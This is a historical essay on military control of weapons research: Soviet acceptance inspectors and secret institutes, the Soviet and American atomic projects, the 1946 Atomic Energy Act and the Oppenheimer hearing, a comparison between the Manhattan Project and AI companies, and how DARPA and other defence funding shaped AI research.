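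Military inspectors rejected a great deal of factory output. In the first nine months of 1940, one munitions factory made 6.6 million shell cases. Its own quality department scrapped 2.74 per cent, and the military representative scrapped a further 10.5 per cent. In early 1934, the Tula gun factory submitted 3,000 carbines for acceptance a total of 23,000 times, or almost eight times each on average. At two armament factories in 1946–47, the rejection rate was over 40 per cent.

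In wartime the standard fell. An order reproduced by Tank Archives (2015) required a five-kilometre test drive for every T-34 tank, but allowed the representative to accept one without a radio, a speedometer or the mechanism for turning the turret if the factory had none. Markevich and Harrison give these figures for the tanks accepted at one large plant, Factory No. 183:

| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
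|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks free of defects (%) | 7 | 14 | 29.4 | 49 |
| Average defects per tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Tanks tested a second time (%) | 36 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Part of the improvement came from workers gaining experience at a factory they had only just assembled from plants evacuated from the war zones. Across the tank industry in July 1943, the representatives eventually accepted 99 per cent of what the factories supplied. Technical faults accounted for 12 per cent of Soviet tank losses during the war.

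### Why the army settled for less than it ordered

A representative who rejected everything would have left the troops with nothing. Harrison and Markevich, in *The Soviet Market for Weapons*, explain the resulting compromise as a "hold-up", in which a supplier exploits a customer who cannot easily leave. In their example, the army pays 1,000 roubles each for 100 good guns. The factory can also make poor lookalikes, which cost it 500 roubles each but are worth only 250 to the army. Finding another supplier would cost the army 45,000 roubles.

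The factory can therefore deliver 40 good guns and 60 poor ones. The army values these at 40,000 + 15,000 = 55,000 roubles, so it loses 45,000, as much as it would lose by leaving. The factory saves only 30,000. The other 15,000 is wasted, because the factory spends 30,000 roubles on poor guns that are worth only 15,000 to the army. Both sides would do better if the factory made only good guns, somewhere between 55 and 70 of them. But anyone can count guns and see that the factory has missed its plan, so it will agree only if the army helps to hide the shortfall.

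The archives fit this account quite well. Factories padded their monthly reports with goods they had not yet made, typically using 5 to 20 days of the next month to catch up. The party's audit commission uncovered many such cases, but military representatives had reported only two of them. In 1944 one representative co-signed a cable claiming 101.5 per cent of the April plan, though he knew the total included part of May's output. He may not have been trading quantity for quality, because the army's supply officers had purchasing plans to meet and so had a reason to sign padded reports even if they got nothing in return.

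A second model, in Markevich and Harrison's appendix, explains why rejections never died out. Suppose the army always expects quality to rise by γ over the last period, and rejects goods in proportion β to any gap between that expectation and what arrives. If quality rises by Δ*q*, the share rejected is

*r* = β(γ − Δ*q*)

Once quality stops rising, Δ*q* is zero and the rejection rate settles at βγ. Suppose quality is measured from 0 to 1, and the army expects a rise of 0.2 and rejects a share of output equal to half the gap between the expected and actual rise. It will then reject 10 per cent of output indefinitely. It has to keep rejecting output because, in the model, the factory keeps quality above its own preferred minimum only in response to rejections. A high rejection rate can therefore be part of a stable bargain, and doesn't show that the army was getting its way.

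In a 1990 study, Alexander calls the arms trade a buyer's market, while Harrison and Markevich call it a seller's market. They differ partly because they use different comparisons. The army had far more power than other Soviet customers, since a tractor buyer could neither station officers at the factory nor claim scarce steel, but it still couldn't switch suppliers. Harrison and Markevich have better evidence on the daily bargaining, though they acknowledge that it over-represents failures because it comes from complaints and audits. Alexander was writing from outside the country, but about a later period.

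In January 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government introduced state inspectors into civilian industry, which served as a rough test of how much inspectors mattered. In July, CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987) reported that industry was slowly recovering from the upheaval, with fewer rejections and some better goods in the shops. By 1990 Alexander judged that the attempt to copy the defence sector had failed. Civilian factories lacked the army's first claim on materials, so an inspector who told them to use better parts could not get those parts for them.

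### Post-box institutes and first departments

Research institutes that worked on weapons often used a post-office box number instead of a public name, and Russians called such an institute a "post-box". Alexander's 1982 study describes civilian scientists who consulted for the military without a security clearance. They received one piece of a problem without its context and sometimes sent their results to a box number.

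Inside a closed institute, a "first department" controlled access to secret papers. According to WordDisk's *First Department*, these departments belonged to the KGB, the political police, and did not answer to the institute's management. The director of a weapons institute might therefore have army officers checking his products and a KGB office checking his documents, without the power to dismiss either. Harrison and Markevich note in *Hierarchies and Markets* that planners, arbitration courts and auditors also supervised the arms industry.

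Secrecy meant that anyone close to military work could hardly ever travel abroad. A designer from the Yakovlev aircraft bureau told Alexander at the Paris Air Show that nobody from the bureau's military side could come. Publishing was difficult too, and some Soviet scientists said that weak researchers did well in secret institutes because few outsiders could criticise their work. Not all of Alexander's sources agreed about this, but he took it seriously. The institutes had more to gain than the scientists, since military sponsorship brought scarce equipment that they could later use for civilian research. This gave directors a reason to accept secret work that their best scientists wanted to avoid.

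### The atomic project under Beria

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the most important Soviet weapons project, the atomic bomb, under a Special Committee rather than the army. Its chairman was Lavrenty Beria, who then headed the NKVD, the political police. Its members included party officials, industrial managers and two physicists, Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. Nobody from the army's high command sat on the committee, whereas a general directed the American project. Prisoners from NKVD camps built many of the project's plants, and the committee could take materials and engineers from almost anywhere, including conventional arms production.

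Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who did not understand the score. He left the committee in December 1945 and was removed as director of his institute the following year. Kurchatov stayed. In spring 1949 the authorities cancelled a conference that was expected to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as ideologically unsound. In one widely repeated account, Kurchatov had warned Beria that there would be no bomb without those theories. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

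The term "police control" needs some qualification, because Beria gave up the interior ministry at the start of 1946 but kept charge of the bomb project as a deputy premier. The project therefore depended on him personally as much as on the police. After his arrest in June 1953, it passed to a new civilian ministry with the deliberately dull name of Medium Machine Building. By then the scientists had worked for eight years in extreme secrecy and with first claim on resources, without entering the army's chain of command.

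### Kitov's network

Anatoly Kitov was an army engineer who had helped found the defence ministry's first computing centre and had written one of the earliest Soviet books on digital computers. The historians Slava Gerovitch (*InterNyet*, 2008) and Benjamin Peters (*How Not to Network a Nation*, 2016) describe what happened to him. In January 1959 he wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, urging the government to use computers in economic planning. The leadership took some interest. That autumn he sent a much bolder plan for a single national network of military computing centres, which would serve the armed forces and also do the economy's calculations in peacetime. In it he also criticised the defence ministry for being slow to adopt computers.

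The proposal went to the defence ministry for review, and a commission under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky rejected it. The Communist Party expelled Kitov, and he lost his senior post at the computing centre. The ministry evidently had the power to keep its computers for itself, even when one of its own officers proposed sharing them and the army might have lost little by it. It is less clear why he was punished. He had proposed sharing military computers with civilians, but he had also embarrassed his superiors in front of Khrushchev, and the ministry might have punished him for that even if it had no objection to sharing.

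The army's refusal did not settle the fate of civilian networks. From 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov promoted a network for the economy that did not depend on military computers. The most damaging opposition came from civilian bodies, especially the finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration, which stood to lose control over economic data. In 1970 the Politburo approved only a much reduced version. The armed forces, meanwhile, had been linking computers for air and missile defence since the 1950s. Military priority helps to explain why the armed forces had networks first, but rivalry between civilian ministries better explains why the economy never got one.

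### What Russia has kept

The original VPK ended with the Soviet Union in 1991. Russia later revived a commission of the same name, which President Vladimir Putin has chaired since 2014. Military representatives still inspect and accept weapons at the factories. Without a central plan for the whole economy, the state can no longer set the army's share of every material in advance, so it relies more on contracts and special laws. A law passed in July 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, lets the government impose special economic measures under which companies may not refuse defence orders.

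First departments also survive in many institutes and universities, but clearing a paper with an institute's own reviewers offers limited protection. In 2022 and 2023, authorities arrested three hypersonic flight specialists at a civilian institute in Novosibirsk for treason. Their colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had repeatedly checked the men's publications and talks and found nothing secret. In 2024, courts sentenced two of the three, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, to 14 and 15 years in prison.

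## Army command of the atomic bomb project and the return to civilian control

American research on the atomic bomb began under civilians, then passed to an army general in 1942 and to a civilian agency at the start of 1947. The same laboratories, and many of the same people, worked under both kinds of control within five years, so the project is an unusually good test of how much difference military command makes.

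### Bush's contracts

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran a private research foundation in Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of scientists to organise research for war. Its members were unpaid and kept their existing posts. The committee could fund research but had no authority to turn the results into weapons. A year later Roosevelt gave Bush a stronger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), and had him report only to the president. Bush had wanted this because he thought nothing got done in Washington unless one organised "under the wing of the president", a remark quoted in the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*.

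The OSRD mostly worked by placing contracts with universities and companies, whose scientists stayed on their employers' payrolls and out of uniform. A large laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed radar in this way. For the bomb, the OSRD had signed ten contracts with twelve institutions by early February 1942, worth a little over $1 million in total. Bush's colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted to pursue all five methods of producing the explosive material until July. At this stage the government set conditions as a customer, and a university that disliked them could decline the contract.

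### Why the Army took over

Bush arranged the transfer. The work was about to move from laboratories to factories, which the OSRD was too small to build. The OSRD spent $14.6 million on the bomb in total, about what the Army spent on it every six days in 1944, based on the daily average of $2.5 million in Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) attributes the choice of the Army to worries about security and the construction experience of its Corps of Engineers. In June 1942 Roosevelt gave the Army the production plants, a special laboratory to design the weapon, and security for the whole project. The OSRD kept the remaining research until December, when the Army began taking over its contracts.

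Civilians had removed most of the usual checks before the Army took charge, so no general had to force his way in, as Ludendorff had in Germany. Wellerstein points out that Roosevelt received information about the bomb only through Bush, and that he approved the programme apparently without consulting any outside body. Wellerstein thinks a wider circle of decision-makers could easily have delayed the bomb or decided against it.

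It is less clear whether the project needed a military commander. Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, the two sites that made the explosive material, accounted for roughly 80 per cent of both labour and cost, while Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, accounted for only about 4 per cent. Wellerstein concludes that the United States would not have had a bomb by the end of the war without an all-out military and industrial effort. But private companies ran the plants, including DuPont at Hanford and Union Carbide at Oak Ridge, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos. Radar also reached the troops without a general in charge of the scientists, although its developers could rely on an existing electronics industry. The Army probably contributed most by quickly building an industry that did not yet exist.

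### What Groves controlled

On 17 September 1942 the Army put the project under Leslie Groves, an engineer who had just overseen the building of the Pentagon and who became a brigadier general six days later. He answered to the Military Policy Committee, whose own report lists its members as Bush, with Conant as his alternate, an admiral, another general and Groves, who was "in executive charge". The Nuclear Museum notes that Bush hoped the committee would give scientists better access to decisions.

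Groves also reported to Henry Stimson, the civilian Secretary of War. In interviews published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves said that there was "nothing between us". He recalled seeing no reason to tell one of his superiors that engineers could not make the porous barrier that one of the Oak Ridge plants depended on. He added that nobody in that superior's position should have let him "go freewheeling". In Feaver's terms, Groves was an agent choosing what his principals heard, and they were lucky that he wanted the same result.

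#### Priority ratings

American manufacturers had to accept orders that carried a government priority rating and fill higher-rated orders first. In July 1942 the project received a rating of AA-3, no better than other war construction. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the project, explains in its history that a higher rating would have attracted attention. But a firm making valves for both Oak Ridge and a higher-rated shipbuilding programme would finish the ships' valves first.

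Groves wanted the power to use AAA, the highest priority rating. On 19 September he wrote a letter granting this power and took it to Donald Nelson, the civilian head of the War Production Board, to sign. Nelson resisted until Groves threatened to go to the president. A history of the episode by Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, describes the threat as a bluff. From 26 September the District could put AAA on individual orders that justified it. It could therefore keep its ordinary rating for most purchases and use AAA to get a single part, such as a valve, that was holding up a plant.

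In June 1943 the War Production Board went further and let the Manhattan District assign priority ratings to its own purchases of machine tools and capital equipment without prior investigation. The board weighed the military's demands against supply for most American programmes, but it gave up part of this role for the bomb. Germany had no civilian body to do this, and its war economy suffered as a result. The District maintains that it kept interference with other programmes to a minimum, though its history is not a neutral source. Wellerstein cites an estimate that the project used more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943. The American economy was large enough to absorb this, but Germany's would not have been.

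#### Staff

Groves at first intended to put the scientists in uniform. In February 1943 the *Groves-Conant Letter* (Groves and Conant, 1943) set out the organisation of Los Alamos for its scientific director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The laboratory would start as a civilian institution, and its scientists would become commissioned officers in 1944 at the earliest. Some of the physicists Oppenheimer most wanted objected, and one of them, Robert Bacher, accepted his post on condition that he would resign the day the laboratory became military. Groves could not replace these experts, which gave them bargaining power that ordinary soldiers lacked, and he never carried out the plan.

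Junior staff had much less. Many young scientists and technicians were liable to the draft, so the Army created a Special Engineer Detachment to assign them to the project as enlisted men. By 1945 it had more than 3,000 members, including 1,800 at Los Alamos, who drilled in the morning before a full day in the laboratories. The Army could also use the draft to remove people. When investigators identified employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley who were passing information to the Soviet Union, the laboratory dismissed them. Where it could, the Army then conscripted them into harmless posts and kept them under observation, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

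#### Compartments

Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". The District's rules allowed people only the information they needed for their jobs and divided them into small teams that could not discuss each other's work. Its staff split up plant blueprints so that no one could infer much from a single sheet. At Oak Ridge, women turned dials to keep needles in position without knowing that they were separating uranium.

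The rules also applied between laboratories. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, director of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, agreed on what the two laboratories' staffs could tell each other. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and excluded several subjects, including weapons and timetables. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

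Edward Condon, a physicist who left Los Alamos after about a month, compared working under these rules to having "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He cited the failure to see that uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, could be produced in sufficient quantity. But the project's report to Roosevelt in June 1942 already listed four ways to produce the explosive material, so the failure Szilard described must have happened earlier, under civilian managers, who had copied the armed services' secrecy rules in 1940.

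The evidence from espionage is mixed as well. Soviet agents got their most useful information from Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had secured fairly open discussion among the scientists. This counts in Groves's favour, but spies also obtained information from Berkeley and Chicago, and his investigators did not discover the Los Alamos leaks until after the war.

### Two attempts at dissent

By early 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb, and its scientists had time to consider how the government would use it. A committee under the physicist James Franck, with Szilard among its members, wrote the Franck Report (1945) for the Secretary of War. It argued that if the United States used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose the world's trust and start an arms race. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, with observers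 from many countries present.

Franck took the report to Washington in June and left it at Stimson's office. It went to the Interim Committee, a group of civilians Stimson had appointed to advise on atomic policy, and then to a panel of four scientists: Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the panel wrote that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and on 21 June the Interim Committee agreed. The committee had recommended using the bomb without warning before it considered the report. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write it, later recalled feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

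A month later Szilard (1945) tried to bypass them with *A Petition to the President of the United States*. He and 69 co-signers argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the Allies had published detailed peace terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. Szilard gave the petition to Compton to send through official channels. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it on to Groves. Groves held it until 1 August, when it reached Stimson's office while President Truman was still abroad. Truman apparently never saw it, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

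Civilians and fellow scientists had at least considered the Franck Report's main proposal before rejecting it, but Groves stopped Szilard's petition by delaying its delivery. Groves had distrusted Szilard for years. In 1942 he had drafted a letter asking for Szilard's internment as an enemy alien, which Stimson refused to sign, and long after the war he still called him "a distinct menace to our success". Wellerstein concludes that scientists who lobbied along lines acceptable to the authorities got a hearing, and that the others were "deliberately blocked". Prompt delivery would probably not have changed Truman's mind, since his advisers had settled the matter and the strike order, which Groves had drafted, had gone out on 25 July. But the signatories could not legally appeal to Congress or the newspapers, so they could reach the president only through Groves, whose plans they opposed.

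### The fight over the 1946 Act

After Japan surrendered, the Army still owned the plants, the laboratories and the bombs. War Department lawyers drafted a bill to replace the wartime arrangement, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. It proposed a part-time commission with a full-time administrator, allowed serving officers to hold these posts, and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. May's House committee planned a single day of hearings.

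Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported the May-Johnson bill because they feared the laboratories would lose their staff if Congress took months to decide who would run them. Younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos thought the bill would make wartime secrecy permanent and let officers direct peacetime research, and they went to Washington to lobby against it. Truman's budget officials objected that the part-time commissioners would be too independent of the president. Truman then withdrew his support for the bill.

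Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill then gained support. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill initially reflected the scientists' views, with a strong focus on research and openness, but late changes added heavy penalties for revealing secrets. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, many in Congress became more worried about secrecy and about excluding the armed forces. Truman signed the compromise bill on 1 August.

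The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilian members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission took over the plants, laboratories and weapons from the Army at the end of the year. The armed forces kept some influence in two ways. The head of the commission's weapons division had to be a serving officer, and the commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy department representatives on military matters. The committee could delay a decision by appealing to the service secretaries, who could take the dispute to the president, the only official who could overrule the commission.

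The Act also defined a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, without an official having to classify it as they did ordinary military information. The rule therefore covered even a bomb design that a professor with no government contract worked out at home. Lawyers still dispute whether the government can constitutionally apply it to private work. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before an appeal court could rule.

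### How much the commission changed

In its first report, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) said that functions "essentially military in character" would stay with the military. Groves then commanded the new joint organisation that handled them. The commission distributed radioactive isotopes for medicine and paid for basic physics, but most of its effort went into weapons. The American stockpile grew from 13 bombs in 1947 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said how many bombs they required, and the commissioners seldom had grounds to challenge them.

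Custody of the finished weapons passed to the military more gradually. The armed forces asked for it in 1948, and Truman refused. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he let the Air Force have the nuclear components of nine bombs. Eisenhower released many more from 1953, and by the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the stockpile. In terms of what the laboratories made and who stored it, the 1946 Act had arguably changed little.

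Civilian control arguably did change who could refuse or contest military plans. The wartime strike order had let commanders drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express permission, and the Act kept weapons out of military hands unless the president directed otherwise. Scientists also gained a formal way to object. In October 1949 the commission's General Advisory Committee, under Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and a majority of the commissioners also opposed it. Truman overruled them in January 1950, but unlike Szilard's petition, their advice had reached him before he decided. The president was still free to side with the military, and he usually did.

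### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer's career shows how a civilian agency could discipline a scientist without commanding him. In 1943 an Army investigator, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party, and listed replacing him as one option. Groves overruled the doubts and ordered a clearance "without delay" because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project".

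In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's deputy, sent the letter of charges. The letter again listed Oppenheimer's old associations, most of which the government had known about for ten years, and added his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard evidence for almost four weeks in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

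Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the 1946 Act as he read it. The Act's test was whether giving someone access would endanger the common defence, which in his view left no room for the person's past performance or usefulness. As commander, he had been able to weigh a security risk against the bomb's completion, and he had put the bomb first. Oppenheimer was less safe under the civilian commission than he had been under Groves, because the commission worked under a stricter test and its chairman, Lewis Strauss, was his personal enemy.

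Without a clearance, Oppenheimer could no longer advise the government on weapons or see secret papers, including ones he had written. The commission did not need a court conviction to impose this sanction, but it could not imprison him or remove him as director of a private institute in Princeton. The same sanction would end the career of a weapons designer who had no civilian post to fall back on, and colleagues with clearances could see what might happen to them if they gave unwelcome advice. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision, saying that the process had been flawed and had violated the commission's own rules.

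### The comparison with AI companies

People have often called for a Manhattan Project for AI, as Martin and Halina already noted in 2019 in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. Those who find the comparison apt usually start with how the government became involved. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* describes how officials and scientists dismissed Szilard's early warnings until experimental results convinced most physicists and the government took over. It predicts the same sequence for AI. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) draws a looser parallel, noting that scientists in several countries knew in advance that their work might transform the world.

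The main dispute is about whether AI has a bottleneck like the production of uranium-235. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that advanced AI may be an input to thousands of products, as most military technologies are, so a government could keep its own secrets without controlling the whole industry. A reply to the essay argues that training on enormous computing clusters is a hard step that a government can monitor, much as it can monitor enrichment plants. The reply is persuasive for the most expensive models but weaker for anything that other companies can reproduce more cheaply a year or two later, because uranium enrichment did not become cheap in the same way.

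The comparison with AI is weakest on secrecy. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, calls secrecy the policy that affected everything the project touched, and sees a contradiction in publicly calling for another such project. Groves built most of his plants from nothing, for a single customer, and could decide from the start who would know what they made. AI companies already sell their models to the public and employ researchers who have published many of their methods. The Army was already guarding almost everything that Congress declared secret in 1946, but a similar law for AI would have to cover knowledge already in use around the world.

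## How military money changes what researchers study

When the Manhattan Project ended, most American physicists returned to universities and were no longer under military command, but the armed forces kept paying for much of their work. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, funding for physics grew 25-fold across the war and the years after it. In 1949, military-related branches of government, including the nominally civilian Atomic Energy Commission, supplied 96 per cent of the money for basic physics in universities. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) gives a figure of 98 per cent for 1954.

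### Forman and Kevles

Both percentages come from the historian Paul Forman, who argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that this money had redirected American physics. His main example was the field that produced the laser and its microwave predecessor, the maser. Charles Townes had led the invention of the maser. In 1958 the Office of Naval Research, whose scientists thought such devices were revolutionising microwave technology, asked him to organise a conference on their technological uses. In Forman's account, sponsors like this paid for equipment, students and meetings in the areas they could use, and physicists gradually moved from explaining nature to building devices that exploited it, without sponsors needing to forbid anything. The physicists believed they were using the military, but Forman thought the military was mostly using them.

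Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*. He did not dispute the scale of the funding, putting federal research spending at about $1 billion a year by the late 1940s and describing defence agencies as the main patrons of civilian science until 1957. But he objected to the idea of distortion, which assumes that physics had a proper course to be distorted from. Nobody can say what that course was, and without military money there might have been less physics. The same patrons also paid for particle accelerators with no obvious military use. Research on laser physicists since then partly supports him. Marlan Scully, for example, worked on devices and on the foundations of quantum theory at the same time, and each line of work helped the other.

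Nearly a quarter of a century after the Soviet collapse, historians were still arguing sharply about the "distorting" effects of military money on physics, according to Berfrois. They disagree less than this suggests. Forman's evidence concerns which topics grew, while Kevles objects to calling the change a distortion because the word implies damage. One can accept that military money redirected physics without a theory of what physics should have been. Physics is a poor test of either view because nearly all the money came from similar sponsors throughout the period. AI is a better test because its main patron stayed the same for decades while the conditions attached to the money changed sharply.

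### AI research with few strings attached

The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field, and companies paid for their own researchers. The military began funding AI almost immediately. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) records that the Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic and which many people regard as the first successful AI program.

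The sums grew after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Licklider justified AI as a key to better military command systems, but he defined the field broadly enough to include theorem proving and language understanding. Allen Newell, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist, recalled, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) quotes him as saying that researchers told the agency about their plans only in general terms.

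This fits Kevles better than Forman. The military affected the field mainly through the choice of people. Most of the money went to MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University, and the office recruited its managers from the researchers it funded. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC and then apparently reviewed it alone. Roland and Shiman note the danger that the preferences of a few institutions could crowd out other approaches. If that happened, the bias came from a small circle of computer scientists, and a civilian agency run the same way could have produced it too.

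### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that restricted military research funding. The wording quoted by the National Research Council allowed basic research only if it was of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. A project on how children learn language would fail this test unless its sponsor could name a military system that needed the answer. Roland and Shiman describe the amendment more broadly, as a ban on basic research at the Department of Defense.

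Congress relaxed the rule a year later, but the department kept the changes it had made to comply. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office, said that his submissions to Congress on AI were written so that "the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations". At first the changes may have affected the paperwork more than the research, because funding for the three main universities hardly fell. But researchers had to produce more interim reports and more tangible results.

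The larger change came under George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. He asked how the agency would measure each proposal's success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. When AI researchers told him to give the money to good people and ask no questions, he called this irresponsible. He cut speech research that had missed its targets and promoted a simulated command centre for the Navy. Basic research's share of the computing office's budget fell from about 60 per cent in the early 1970s to 42 per cent in the 1980 budget. If the total had stayed the same, funding for basic research would have fallen by 30 per cent.

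Forman's argument looks much stronger here, since the military was funding the same universities as before and their research moved towards applications once the funding conditions changed. Mansfield wanted his amendment to reduce the military's hold on academic science, but it gave the researchers who stayed on military money a stronger reason to do military work.

Researchers also faced doubts about AI from outside the military. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's civilian research council. It helped persuade DARPA to move money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where researchers had built Shakey, an early mobile robot. A civilian funder might also have lost patience with researchers who had promised too much.

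Military funding for a specific goal sometimes produced results with wider uses. From 1971 DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years on systems that could understand continuous speech, then ended the programme amid a dispute over how to test them. One of the projects, at Carnegie Mellon, pioneered the use of hidden Markov models, a statistical method of inferring words from sounds. Dragon Systems later built its commercial dictation software on that work.

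### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year plan to spend $1 billion on machine intelligence. Japan had just started a large computing programme, and the Reagan administration was expanding the defence budget. DARPA chose one application for each armed service: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. About 60 per cent of the money went to industry. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

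The National Research Council's figures for federal AI funding, in millions of dollars, show what happened to the balance between basic and applied work:

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 86 |
| Applied research | 61.5 | 188 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |
| Basic research as share of total (%) | 42 | 31 |
| Defence share of basic research (%) | 73 | 59 |

Either historian could cite this table as evidence. Basic research fell as a share of the total, as Forman would expect, but its funding almost doubled. By 1988 the field was more military in its aims but also had more money for theory. Some of the increase came from civilian agencies, whose funding for basic AI research rose from $12 million to $35 million.

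By 1993 DARPA had spent the extra $1 billion without achieving machine intelligence, though the programme did produce useful advances in computing. Its managers turned to "high performance computing" instead. The commercial market for specialised computers for AI programs collapsed when cheaper workstations could do the same job. Companies that had followed the military into the field therefore bore some of the risk of its choices.

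DARPA also paid for the history of the programme, and Roland and Shiman encountered the problem they were studying. Duke University, which employed them, wanted the contract to require their best effort, while DARPA's agents wanted it to require an acceptable manuscript. The second contract, signed in 1995, required approval before publication. A new office director then decided to cancel it, reasoning that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and critics would use an unfavourable one against the agency. He changed his mind, but later withdrew support again. Roland finished the book with money from Duke. He found no sign of a cover-up, and says that DARPA's staff could not understand why he wanted the documents he asked for.

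### Does defence research displace private research?

Economists have asked whether military funding displaces research that companies would have paid for themselves. A company might use a government grant to hire engineers it already planned to hire, or the grant might raise wages and make engineers too expensive for everyone else. Or the government might cover the costly early work and make further private research worthwhile.

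Governments may fund industries that were about to grow anyway, so a simple comparison cannot settle the question. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) avoided this problem by using predicted changes in defence research spending, because defence budgets rise and fall with wars and threats, largely regardless of how promising a particular industry looks to investors. The study applied this method to industries across the rich countries of the OECD and to firms in France.

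"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to a further 5 to 6 per cent rise in privately funded research. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, reported 4.3 per cent from an earlier draft, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the method. If a government spends $100 million a year on aerospace research and companies spend $200 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $10 million to $12 million. The study also found gains in productivity and increases in private research in the same industry abroad.

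The study is good evidence against displacement within an industry, but it doesn't settle whether defence money changes the direction of research. If companies add their own money wherever the defence ministry spends, the ministry redirects more research than its own budget pays for. The study also doesn't show that defence money draws in more private research than civilian money would have. A health ministry with the same budget might have drawn in just as much, on different subjects.

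### Open and specified topics

An Air Force programme that makes small research grants to small firms gives more direct evidence on the effect of funding conditions. Its competitions have traditionally specified in great detail what the Air Force wants. One asked for an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added "open" competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need.

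In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, and the budget determined the score needed to win. Firms just above and just below that score should be very similar, so any later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

Winning an open grant raised a firm's chance of getting a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, compared with an average of about 17 per cent. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a grant on a specified topic had no positive effect on any of these, but it made the firm more likely to win further grants from the same programme, which the study calls lock-in. The open grants were worth only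 about $50,000 each, compared with $150,000 for the others.

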